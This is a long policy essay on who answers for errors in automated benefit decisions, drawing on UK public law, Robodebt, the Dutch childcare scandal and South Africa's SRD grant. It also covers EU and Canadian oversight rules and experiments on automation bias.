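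The argument is attractive because the duty belongs to the authority. In Leila's case, the official did not know how reliable the software was, and the manager had not seen the test. Ignorance might excuse each of them personally, but it would be a poor excuse for the agency, which had the test result in its files. The duty would also cover decisions to which the statutory safeguards for automated decisions do not apply because an official was meaningfully involved.

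Huq uses homelessness decisions as an example. Council officers gather evidence, decide what the council owes each applicant and write personal housing plans, often with large caseloads spread over several computer systems, according to MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), a blog post from the UK government's housing ministry. A council might buy software to read applicants' medical letters and recommend whether each person is vulnerable enough to have priority for housing. On Huq's approach, the council would need some basis for believing that the tool could judge vulnerability in the sense the law requires, and that it worked for people like the applicant. It would not be enough for the officer to check that the software had the right letters. If the tool only put the letters in date order, the council could reasonably ask for much less.

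An applicant can ask for a review of the decision, and the reviewing officer must then actively and independently reconsider the case. Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* warns that officers who delegate substantial parts of this judgement to AI would deprive the review of its substance. If both the original and reviewing officers read the same software's summary, the applicant may not get an independent second opinion, even though a second officer has reviewed the case.

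### How far a court would go

The courts apply the duty to inquire with restraint. In a 2014 case brought by the Plantagenet Alliance over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A claimant cannot win just by showing that further inquiries would have been sensible. Under the Wednesbury standard, the court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. But in *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

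Under that standard, a challenge to the system that refused Leila might well fail. In the supplier's test, it wrongly recommended refusal in only 1 per cent of cases. A judge could think the agency was unwise to launch it without telling the manager the result, and still accept that a reasonable agency might have been satisfied with the test. An agency that had not tested the software would have a much weaker defence.

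Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* (2025) Huq discusses, thinks the duty to inquire should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts that the Wednesbury standard is sufficient and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is flexible enough. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

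The two standards would probably lead to the same outcome for the agency that did no testing. They might lead to different outcomes for Leila's agency, which tested its software but did too little about what it found. A court applying Craig's standard could ask why the agency did not exempt jobs that claimants said had ended, since this change was cheap and obvious. Under the existing standard, the agency might only have to show that its choice was not irrational. Craig's approach would therefore protect more claimants, but judges would have to assess technical choices that they have usually left to the administration.

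### When the output becomes binding

Public law also limits how an official may use an automated system's output. An official with discretion must not fetter it by treating a policy as so binding that they refuse to consider exceptions. Sales explains that an authority may adopt a general policy if it remains willing to listen to someone with an unusual case. The same principle can make it unlawful for an official to follow an algorithm unthinkingly. The authority also must not hand the decision to someone else. In a 1992 case, a court criticised the Home Secretary for acting as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice.

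Sales thinks an official can lawfully use an automated system as an aid if they exercise meaningful oversight, have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data. German law sets stricter conditions for full automation. Mitrou and colleagues explain that a German authority may issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for assessment.

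The rule against fettering would not have helped Leila challenge the mistake about her income. The law set the limit at £1,000, so the official had no discretion to fetter and got the facts wrong. But suppose the law also allowed exceptions for hardship, and Leila had written that she was behind with her rent. If the official never considered an exception because the screen showed "Refuse", the refusal could be unlawful even if the software had calculated her income correctly.

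Consistency also has value in law. Sales notes that when an authority has adopted an internal policy for deciding applications, people are sometimes entitled to have it follow that policy, and software can help it treat similar cases alike. An official who overrides outputs at random exercises discretion poorly. Officials are legally expected to consider whether the case before them calls for an exception, and a target of 40 cases leaves them less time to do so.

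Claimants may also struggle to prove what happened. Judicial review normally relies on written evidence, and courts seldom order public bodies to disclose documents. But public bodies have a duty of candour, which requires them to explain the relevant facts even when these damage their case. Sales suggests that when there are signs of a wider fault in an automated system, courts could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces, since the authority holds that information. The agency would then have to collect accounts from the developer, supplier and manager, which Leila could not do herself.

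The deadline is another obstacle. A claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at most. Leila's appeal took four months, so even if the hearing had revealed the rule about old jobs, she would have been too late to challenge it unless the court extended the deadline. Sales thinks courts should be more willing to do this when a system is opaque.

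## Who answered for failures in Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa

Leila and her agency are imaginary, but real governments have made similar mistakes on a far larger scale. Their failures offer a rough test of whether partial automation hides responsibility. If it does, responsibility should be easier to establish in Australia's Robodebt scheme and South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, where software did nearly all the work, than in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where a model picked out applications and officials reviewed them. The questions for each case are what the system did, what officials did, who knew about the errors, who explained them and who bore the consequences.

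### A year's income divided by 26

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of social security. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the scheme relied on tax office figures covering longer periods. The software divided the income for each period evenly among its fortnights and compared each share with what the person had declared. The Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) describes this method, called income averaging, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

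Take a person who earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then earns nothing in 13 fortnights on benefit, and declares all of this correctly. Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100:

| | Income per fortnight on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
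|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$650 |

The software would calculate that this person owed A$5,850 when they owed nothing. Someone who had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it would have the same annual total, so the tax figure could justify an inquiry but not establish a debt. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert witness to the later inquiry, notes that the method suited students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

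Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. Under the new scheme, recipients had to explain the difference. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person contacted in 2016 might have needed five-year-old payslips. If recipients did not supply enough information, the department decided that they owed the money. It could then deduct the money from their future benefits, seize their tax refunds or take it from their bank accounts.

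The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Holmes was referring to the scheme "at its outset", and the department later brought staff back into parts of the process but kept averaging income. Those staff could make the process less confusing for people, but they could not correct the amount it calculated.

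### Who knew about Robodebt

People could see what was wrong without inspecting complicated code. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 yet continued for almost three more years. Beach records that the government kept it going despite legal advice that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt, and despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting the method.

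Those tribunals could correct the debts of people who appealed, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention and a way of publishing first-level decisions that raised wider legal questions. It also called for genuine consultation with frontline staff and better ways for them to report problems.

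A full explanation came only once an inquiry had the power to demand one. The Commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to the preface to its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes found it remarkable that people seemed to have had so little interest in whether the scheme was legal. The inquiry's central finding was that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

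### Explanations without prosecutions

The Royal Commission referred five officials and Scott Morrison to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Morrison had been social services minister when the Robodebt scheme began and later became prime minister (Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*). In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024)). It later reversed that decision and began an investigation in April 2025.

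This time the NACC found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. In 2017, Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The NACC cleared the other four. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading (SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*).

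The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal court, although this rule may help an inquiry obtain candid answers. In Bovens's terms, the officials had to explain themselves and a forum judged their conduct, but they did not face the most serious possible consequence.

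Other penalties were limited too. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct, including two former heads of the department. Only those still employed could receive a penalty such as a fine or demotion. The Royal Commission had recommended making clear that the commissioner could investigate former agency heads, and allowing disciplinary declarations against former staff.

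The government, and so taxpayers, bore most of the financial cost. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Besides refunding or cancelling debts, it paid about A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants' lawyers sought more. In June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation, for which about 125,000 people had registered (The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026)). After deducting A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation, payments would average about A$3,500 if everyone who registered qualifies.

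Many people in the robodebt class action are still waiting for payment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October, gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. Payments that require individual assessment should start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

The new settlement also covers a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. Beach called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and criticised ministers as well as officials. The parties settled, so no court tried the misfeasance claim, and the settlement does not establish which individuals would have been liable.

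### A Dutch file with a hidden warning

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and might later have to prove what they had spent. Recanati (2024) writes in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* that a tax authority algorithm wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. This common summary of the scandal attributes too much to the software.

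From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model trained on earlier applications to score new ones. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but they received no information about why the model had scored an application highly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). So they could only search the whole file or ask the parents for more proof.

This kind of search can seem to confirm the model. An official who looks hard enough at a year of contracts, invoices and bank statements may well find a missing signature or an unexplained difference of a few euros. An ordinary file might contain the same fault, but nobody would have looked for it. And because fraud is rare, many parents with high scores would have been honest even if the model was fairly accurate.

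In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported on its investigation into the tax authority's use of nationality data. It found that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator of risk, although people without Dutch nationality could be fully entitled to the benefit. The tax authority had also kept records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens when it no longer needed them. Staff also used nationality data in their own searches for organised fraud. The regulator concluded that the tax authority had processed the data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

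Some families came under suspicion without the model being involved. A fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies, and officials stopped benefits to the agencies' clients before establishing what each parent had done.

### All or nothing

Families had to repay such large sums because of how the tax authority interpreted the law, not because of the score or the fraud team's suspicion. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years, the authority read the law as requiring it to reclaim the whole benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share.

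A hypothetical family has a childcare bill of €12,000. The benefit covers 90 per cent, or €10,800, and the parents owe the remaining €1,200. They can prove that they paid €700 of it, so the documented cost is €11,500. Under a proportionate rule, they would keep 90 per cent of that, €10,350, and repay €450. The all-or-nothing rule would have required them to repay the full €10,800, which is 24 times as much.

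A perfectly fair model would have spread these demands more evenly without making them smaller. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the strict reading until October 2019. Managers made matters worse by denying payment plans to parents whom staff had labelled, often without good evidence, as acting intentionally or with gross negligence.

People inside and outside the authority had warned about its conduct. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote a memo arguing that it had treated parents at one childcare agency wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017, when the authority could still have avoided much of the later harm, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in the same affair.

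A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government. Although the blame was shared, each had done something identifiable. Parliament had passed a harsh law, ministers and managers had pursued fraud aggressively, and judges had upheld the results. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), looked at Dutch anti-fraud policy more widely and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

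The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. That same month, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority because they thought politicians should answer for the affair in parliament. Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines officially recorded the violations, but they moved money from one part of the state to another and did not penalise any individual.

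The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000, around twice the number in Recanati's summary, and was still processing claims for further losses.

### Any deposit counts as income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to help people through the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly 8 million working-age adults. Applicants qualify only if their income is R624 a month or less. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks this automatically by comparing applicants' details with government databases and asking banks how much money has entered their accounts.

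Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, described how these checks go wrong. A person may remain in a tax, student aid or unemployment insurance database after their circumstances have changed. The bank check treats every deposit as income. If a woman without earnings receives R700 from her brother to buy food for their mother, the check counts her as above the limit.

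She could appeal, but the regulations barred any evidence that was not in her original application. An appeal body that saw only the R700 deposit would have no good reason to change the result. In *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, Roberts (2026) reports the applicants' argument that the databases had a 33 per cent error rate and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. A high failure rate is poor evidence that most appeals are weak when people cannot explain a deposit.

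The state accepted that the databases were unreliable, and Twala notes that SASSA's own reports had called the bank check a blunt instrument. The applicants also cited a 2021 report on social policy options by university researchers and a National Treasury team. It suggested that, under an earlier version of the grant, old employment data led the system to reject an estimated 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. A government team therefore knew that errors on this scale were possible.

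The role of officials in individual cases is less clear. Twala called the bank check fully automated and said that it took precedence if it conflicted with a database. Yet Twala also objected that officials had unfettered discretion to resolve such conflicts, although they would have had little to resolve if the bank result always prevailed.

### Software or a lower limit?

Approvals for a South African social grant fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations made applications online-only. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes a drastic fall in successful applications to the updated digital process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so many people could have lost the grant even if every automated check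 had been accurate.

The government raised the limit to R624 in August 2022 after a legal challenge. By March 2023 approvals had recovered to 8.3 million, although people still had to apply online and pass the automated checks. This suggests that the limit caused much of the fall, but other things also changed over those months, so the recovery does not show exactly how much.

In January 2025 Twala ruled that the online-only rule, the provisions for database and bank checks, and the ban on new evidence in appeals were unconstitutional. The judge also ordered the government to count only regular receipts as income and to plan increases in the grant and its income limit. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but it had budgeted for only 10.5 million. Twala concluded that the government had used the checks to keep numbers and costs down. If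 so, some wrongful refusals were useful to the government, and it had little reason to correct the software. The Treasury disputed Twala's conclusion and said that the checks prevented fraud and waste.

Few of the people who ran the grant explained it in court. Twala found that SASSA and the Department of Social Development had "totally abdicated their responsibilities" by failing to answer the case fully and leaving the Treasury to do so. The Treasury could explain the budget, but another body ran the checks.

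Twala gave the government permission to appeal two months later (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). At the hearing in August 2026, the state's lawyer said that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis" in a system holding about 15 million people (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The concern is plausible, given that number. If officials spent ten minutes a month on each person, the work would take 2.5 million hours a month, or nearly 18,000 people working 140 hours each. But if they examined only a million disputed results, about 1,200 people could do it. Twala's order struck down the database and bank provisions altogether instead of requiring officials to examine only disputed results.

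Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not given judgment on 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant to March 2028, while its plan for a permanent replacement is on hold until the ruling. Twala ordered the state to pay the applicants' legal costs but did not award compensation to people the checks had wrongly refused, or identify any official as personally at fault.

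### Was responsibility clearer without an official?

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | South African grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Averaged income and generated debts | Selected applications for review | Checked records and deposits against the income limit |
| What officials did | Approved the method and defended it | Reviewed files, stopped payments and reclaimed whole benefits | Set the rules, with an unclear role in individual cases |
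| Who knew of problems | Tribunals, government lawyers and some senior officials | A legal adviser, her superiors and the ombudsman | The agency, the department and the Treasury |
| Who explained them | Ministers and officials, before a Royal Commission | Ministers and officials, before parliament | Mainly the Treasury, in court |
| Who bore consequences | Taxpayers, and some officials through findings or discipline | Taxpayers, and a government that resigned | The state for legal costs, with an appeal pending |

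Robodebt shows that responsibility can be hard to place even when officials are removed from individual decisions. Its central rule was a single division, but it took a Royal Commission and a corruption investigation to establish who had known the rule was unlawful. Much of the difficulty arose because people ignored legal advice or misled others, which they could also have done to defend a paper-based scheme.

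The South African case partly supports the opposite view. The regulations provided for the database and bank checks, so applicants could challenge the rules without proving what an official had thought about each refusal. Danielle Johnson and the other Universal Credit claimants in Britain had the same advantage. But they had it because the rules were public, and a government can also publish the rules of a partly automated system. South Africa's public rules also did not ensure that the agencies running the checks would explain them properly.

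The Dutch model created a problem specific to shared decisions. Its designers had not reviewed the family's file, and the official who had reviewed it did not know why the model had selected it. Neither could have given the parents a full explanation. But this problem does not account for the all-or-nothing rule, which officials applied openly and judges repeatedly approved.

The inquiries and courts in these scandals concentrated on ministers, senior officials and institutions. Frontline officials were not the main target of blame in any of them, although the idea of a moral crumple zone might suggest that they would be. This may be because the failures affected too many people for one caseworker's mistake to explain them.

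Three cases can disprove the claim that full automation always makes responsibility clear, but they cannot show whether partial automation makes it less clear on average. The countries have different laws, courts and politics, and only one of the three systems clearly relied on officials to review individual files. All three are also famous because somebody exposed them, and if partial automation hides responsibility well, its worst examples may never have become scandals. A fairer comparison would measure how often and how quickly one agency found the cause of ordinary errors, both in decisions an official had reviewed and in decisions software had made alone.

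## Safeguards for human judgement and how well they work

The EU and Canada have both adopted rules for software that only advises an official, and researchers have tested several ways of making people less likely to follow a wrong output. The rules cover who should oversee a system in much more detail than the time and information that person needs, though the experiments suggest these matter at least as much.

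### What the EU and Canada require

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. *Article 14* requires providers, the organisations that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any case. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

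The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for deployers, the bodies that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them.

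These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The rules for sensitive uses such as benefits, asylum and policing now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, has appeared so far.

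Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A benefits office could therefore appoint a trained official with full authority to override the system, and still give that official 40 files a day. The "necessary support" that the article requires arguably includes time, but the article does not specify this. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. That context includes the official's caseload, which the provider does not set.

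The Act is stricter about biometric identification, requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is justified because, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. But EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. It is also uncertain how much a second person adds. Skitka's pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, but the pairs worked together, whereas the Act requires separate checks.

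The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, according to its preamble. Robodebt's averaging would probably not have counted as AI, nor would the invented rule under which Leila lost her disability allowance.

Canada's rules are broader. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement in a federal administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes hand-written rules, as well as a score, summary or recommendation shown to an officer who then decides. However, the guide excludes systems that automate calculations or apply clear legal criteria without replacing judgement. A department could argue that dividing a year's income by 26 is only a calculation,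 and the software that counted Danielle Johnson's two wages in one month was doing a sum that the regulations prescribed.

The duties in Canada increase with the likely impact of the decision. The table shows some of them as they stood in the 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025:

| Impact | Human involvement | Training for staff | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or none | Not required | None | None |
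| II: moderate | Not required | Documentation | None |
| III: high | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | A human makes the final decision | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | The Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire a department answers to work out a system's level. The 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and another 41 questions ask what the department has done to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for those measures, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points scores 56 per cent, which is level III. After the deduction it scores 48 per cent, which is level II, and under the 2023 text an official would no longer have to make the final decision. That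 could be reasonable, because good testing may protect people better than an official's signature. The instruction to choose the lowest-scoring answer when the answer is unknown is harder to defend, because it lets a department that knows little about a risk report a smaller one.

Even at level IV, the table does not include how long the official should spend on a file. The safeguards below are meant to fill that gap.

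### Deciding before seeing the output

Officials who have not yet seen the system's recommendation, such as "Refuse", have to read the file to form an opinion. If the system shows its recommendation only afterwards and the two disagree, the official has a reason to look at the case again.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea, among others, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people online to reduce the carbohydrate in a meal by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw its suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. All these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately, though they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings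 to the designs that most reduced this overreliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who do not, so an agency should not expect them to work equally well for all its staff.

The participants were not officials, and nobody lost a benefit if they chose the wrong ingredient. The larger obstacle is time. In the imaginary office where a full check takes 25 minutes, judging all 40 files first would take 1,000 minutes, or two and a half working days for one official.

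A wrong refusal usually hurts the claimant most, so the office could use this procedure mainly for recommended refusals. It would have to include enough recommended grants as well, or officials would soon realise that every file without a visible recommendation was a recommended refusal. If the office had time for 11 such files a day, it might choose six recommended refusals and five recommended grants, and accept that officials would sign the other refusals in the usual way.

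### Equal effort and protected time

If officials must fill in a form to reject an output but can accept it with a click, the office can shorten the form or ask for a reason in both cases. A useful reason for accepting would name a fact in the file, such as "payslips for April and May confirm the income", because an official cannot easily write that without opening the payslips. The annotation experiment, in which extra effort discouraged corrections, is some evidence that the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting matters. No comparable test with officials appears to exist.

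However, asking for more explanations leaves less time for checking. Writing a one-minute note on each of 40 files takes 40 minutes, nearly as long as two full checks. The office could save most of that time by making rejection a single click and asking for reasons afterwards for a random sample of accepted and rejected cases.

Protected time means that a manager keeps caseloads low enough for officials to do the checks the manual requires. This is the most expensive safeguard and probably the most important, because the others work only if somebody opens the file. With 40 files and two wrong outputs a day, the imaginary official corrects about 0.55 errors on average. If the agency hires a second official and gives each of them 20 files, they can check three-quarters of the files and correct an average of 1.5 errors a day, about one more than before.

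If each error costs a claimant £1,200, as Leila's did, the second official saves claimants about £1,140 a day, probably several times what the official earns in a day. But the agency pays both the salary and the restored benefits, so its accounts would show two costs and no gain. This may explain why managers find this safeguard easy to postpone.

### Explanations and training

Explanations are supposed to help officials see when an output is wrong, but the evidence is discouraging. In Buçinca's experiment, simple explanations prevented fewer mistakes than making people think first. The Dutch police officers' trust in a recommendation did not change significantly when the system explained it.

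One problem is that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out what the official needs. "Income of £1,150 exceeds the limit of £1,000" would have correctly explained why Leila was refused, but it would have been more useful to show the official that the tax record listed two jobs, that Leila said one had ended in March, and that she had attached a letter about it. The software would need some one-off programming to compare the form with the record, and the official could then settle the conflict in a minute or two.

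Training has a similar limit. When Skitka taught students about the two kinds of automation error, they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the system had not flagged. A general course that might satisfy the AI Act's awareness requirement could therefore help officials question a system's output without helping them notice what it has missed. A day's course also takes as much time as 16 full checks.

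Officials would gain more from knowing how their own system tends to fail. In Leila's case, the supplier's test showed that most of the software's errors involved jobs that had ended. If only five or six files a day mention such a job, the official has time to check them all and will catch most of the errors with no change to the caseload. The developer's team could have explained this in one email. Secrecy like Allegheny County's towards its call screeners therefore makes errors harder to catch, a drawback the county may not have considered.

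### Holding reviewers to account for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their flight simulator again for *Accountability and Automation Bias*, published in 2000. They told students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part of it each group had to justify. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Students who had to answer for other things, such as their response speed, did not show the same reduction.

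A benefits office that measures how many files officials complete holds them accountable for speed. The experiment suggests that this does not improve accuracy, and that a manager who wants officials to check outputs should ask them about their checks.

But students may respond to such pressure more readily than experienced staff. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no difference to their errors, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. It is unclear how an employer could produce that feeling. Threatening to punish officials for errors they had no time to find would be more likely to make them write records that protect themselves.

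### Overseers and a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight on a larger scale in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some were given an AI that discriminated, and others were given one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow the recommendations of either.

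The overseers did not prevent the discrimination. Those who used the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Individual reviewers are likely to miss this kind of fault because discrimination is often a pattern across many decisions. An official who opens one file at a time may never see two similar applicants whom the system has treated differently. An analyst with the records of 10,000 cases is far more likely to find the pattern. An agency should not rely on case officials, however conscientious, to protect people from a biased model.

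Of these experiments on remedies, only the test of explanations with Dutch police officers studied public officials. The others studied students, pilots, people recruited online, and human resources and banking staff. Most other research on officials, such as the work on the American child welfare hotline, observed how they used a system but did not test ways to improve their oversight of it.

### Planted errors and second looks

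An office can plant wrong outputs to find out how many its officials catch. Staff prepare a realistic file with a wrong recommendation, put it in an official's queue, and stop the decision before it reaches anyone. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage.

The planted errors also remind people that errors exist. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Officials who rarely see wrong outputs may also become worse at recognising them, although reading a benefit claim is a different task from searching a picture.

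One file with a planted error each day would take an official between 4 and 25 minutes. After 50 working days, an official with time to check 11 files in 40 would have caught about 14 of the 50 planted errors. If everyone in the office caught about as many, the manager would know the problem was the caseload. If one official caught three and the rest caught 14, the manager would have reason to talk to that official. A manager could easily misuse these figures by disciplining everyone for missing errors in files they had no time to open.

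Planted errors show only whether officials catch the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. To find other mistakes, the agency can take a random sample of the outputs that officials accepted and have specialists decide those cases again, without seeing the output or the first decision.

Checking a sample of refusals takes little staff time. If 15,000 of the 60,000 applications in Leila's agency receive a recommended refusal each year, and officials send out 435 wrong refusals, a sample of 300 refusals would contain about nine wrong ones. Reading 300 files at 25 minutes each takes about 19 working days, spread over a year. The estimate would be rough, with a range of about 150 to 700 wrong refusals a year, but most of the nine files would involve a job that had ended. Counting overrides could not have revealed that pattern, because nobody had overridden these refusals.

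Re-examination also changes the official's incentives. An official who fears blame only for overriding the system has good reason to accept a doubtful output. If someone may reopen accepted cases as well, accepting is no longer the safe choice. But the method depends on how well the specialists do their work. Inspectors of asylum casework in Britain found that much of the work by the people assessing decisions was unsatisfactory.

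### Owners, logs and registers

Somebody has to be able to act on what these checks find. Canada's directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another person named by the department's head, responsible for assessing, testing and monitoring the system and for training the staff who use it. In Leila's agency, an official with authority over both the rule and the caseload could have compared the error rate with the number of checks. Naming such an official takes almost no effort, but it helps only if that person hears about problems. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems.

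There is little direct evidence that named owners reduce errors. Robodebt had many senior officials in charge, and some ignored or concealed legal advice. A named owner does make it easier for a court or parliament to know whom to question, even when the owner has behaved badly.

Logs help answer those questions. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That would have covered Leila's four-month appeal, but not an inquiry like the one into Dutch childcare benefits, which began years after many of the decisions. Storage is cheap, so the main drawback of keeping logs longer is the loss of privacy, since they contain personal data. An agency could keep a full record for a random sample of cases. It could also keep its test results and design decisions, which contain far less about individuals, for as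 long as it uses the system.

Public registers list the systems that a government uses. De Troya and colleagues examined a welfare tool used by a Dutch municipality, whose register listed 18 systems in use and two that it had retired. The register's entry for the tool gave its data sources, the laws it applied, the caseworker's role and the procedure for complaints. But a group of eight municipal staff, ombudsman staff and campaigners mapped the system together and identified dangers they could not have found from the register alone, including ways a claimant might be unable to contest a wrong decision.

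Few claimants will read such a register. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. De Troya's team describes proposals to write registers instead for ombudsmen, regulators and campaign groups, who can understand the details and act on them. The team also cites Nieuwenhuizen, who found that compiling a register has a "disciplinary effect" because staff have to find out which systems they have and what the risks are. That benefit seems more realistic than public trust, but it depends on somebody checking the entries. Amsterdam's register still contained flattering claims about Smart Check after the pilot had contradicted them. Canada's first federal AI register is an early version that staff assembled from existing documents, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

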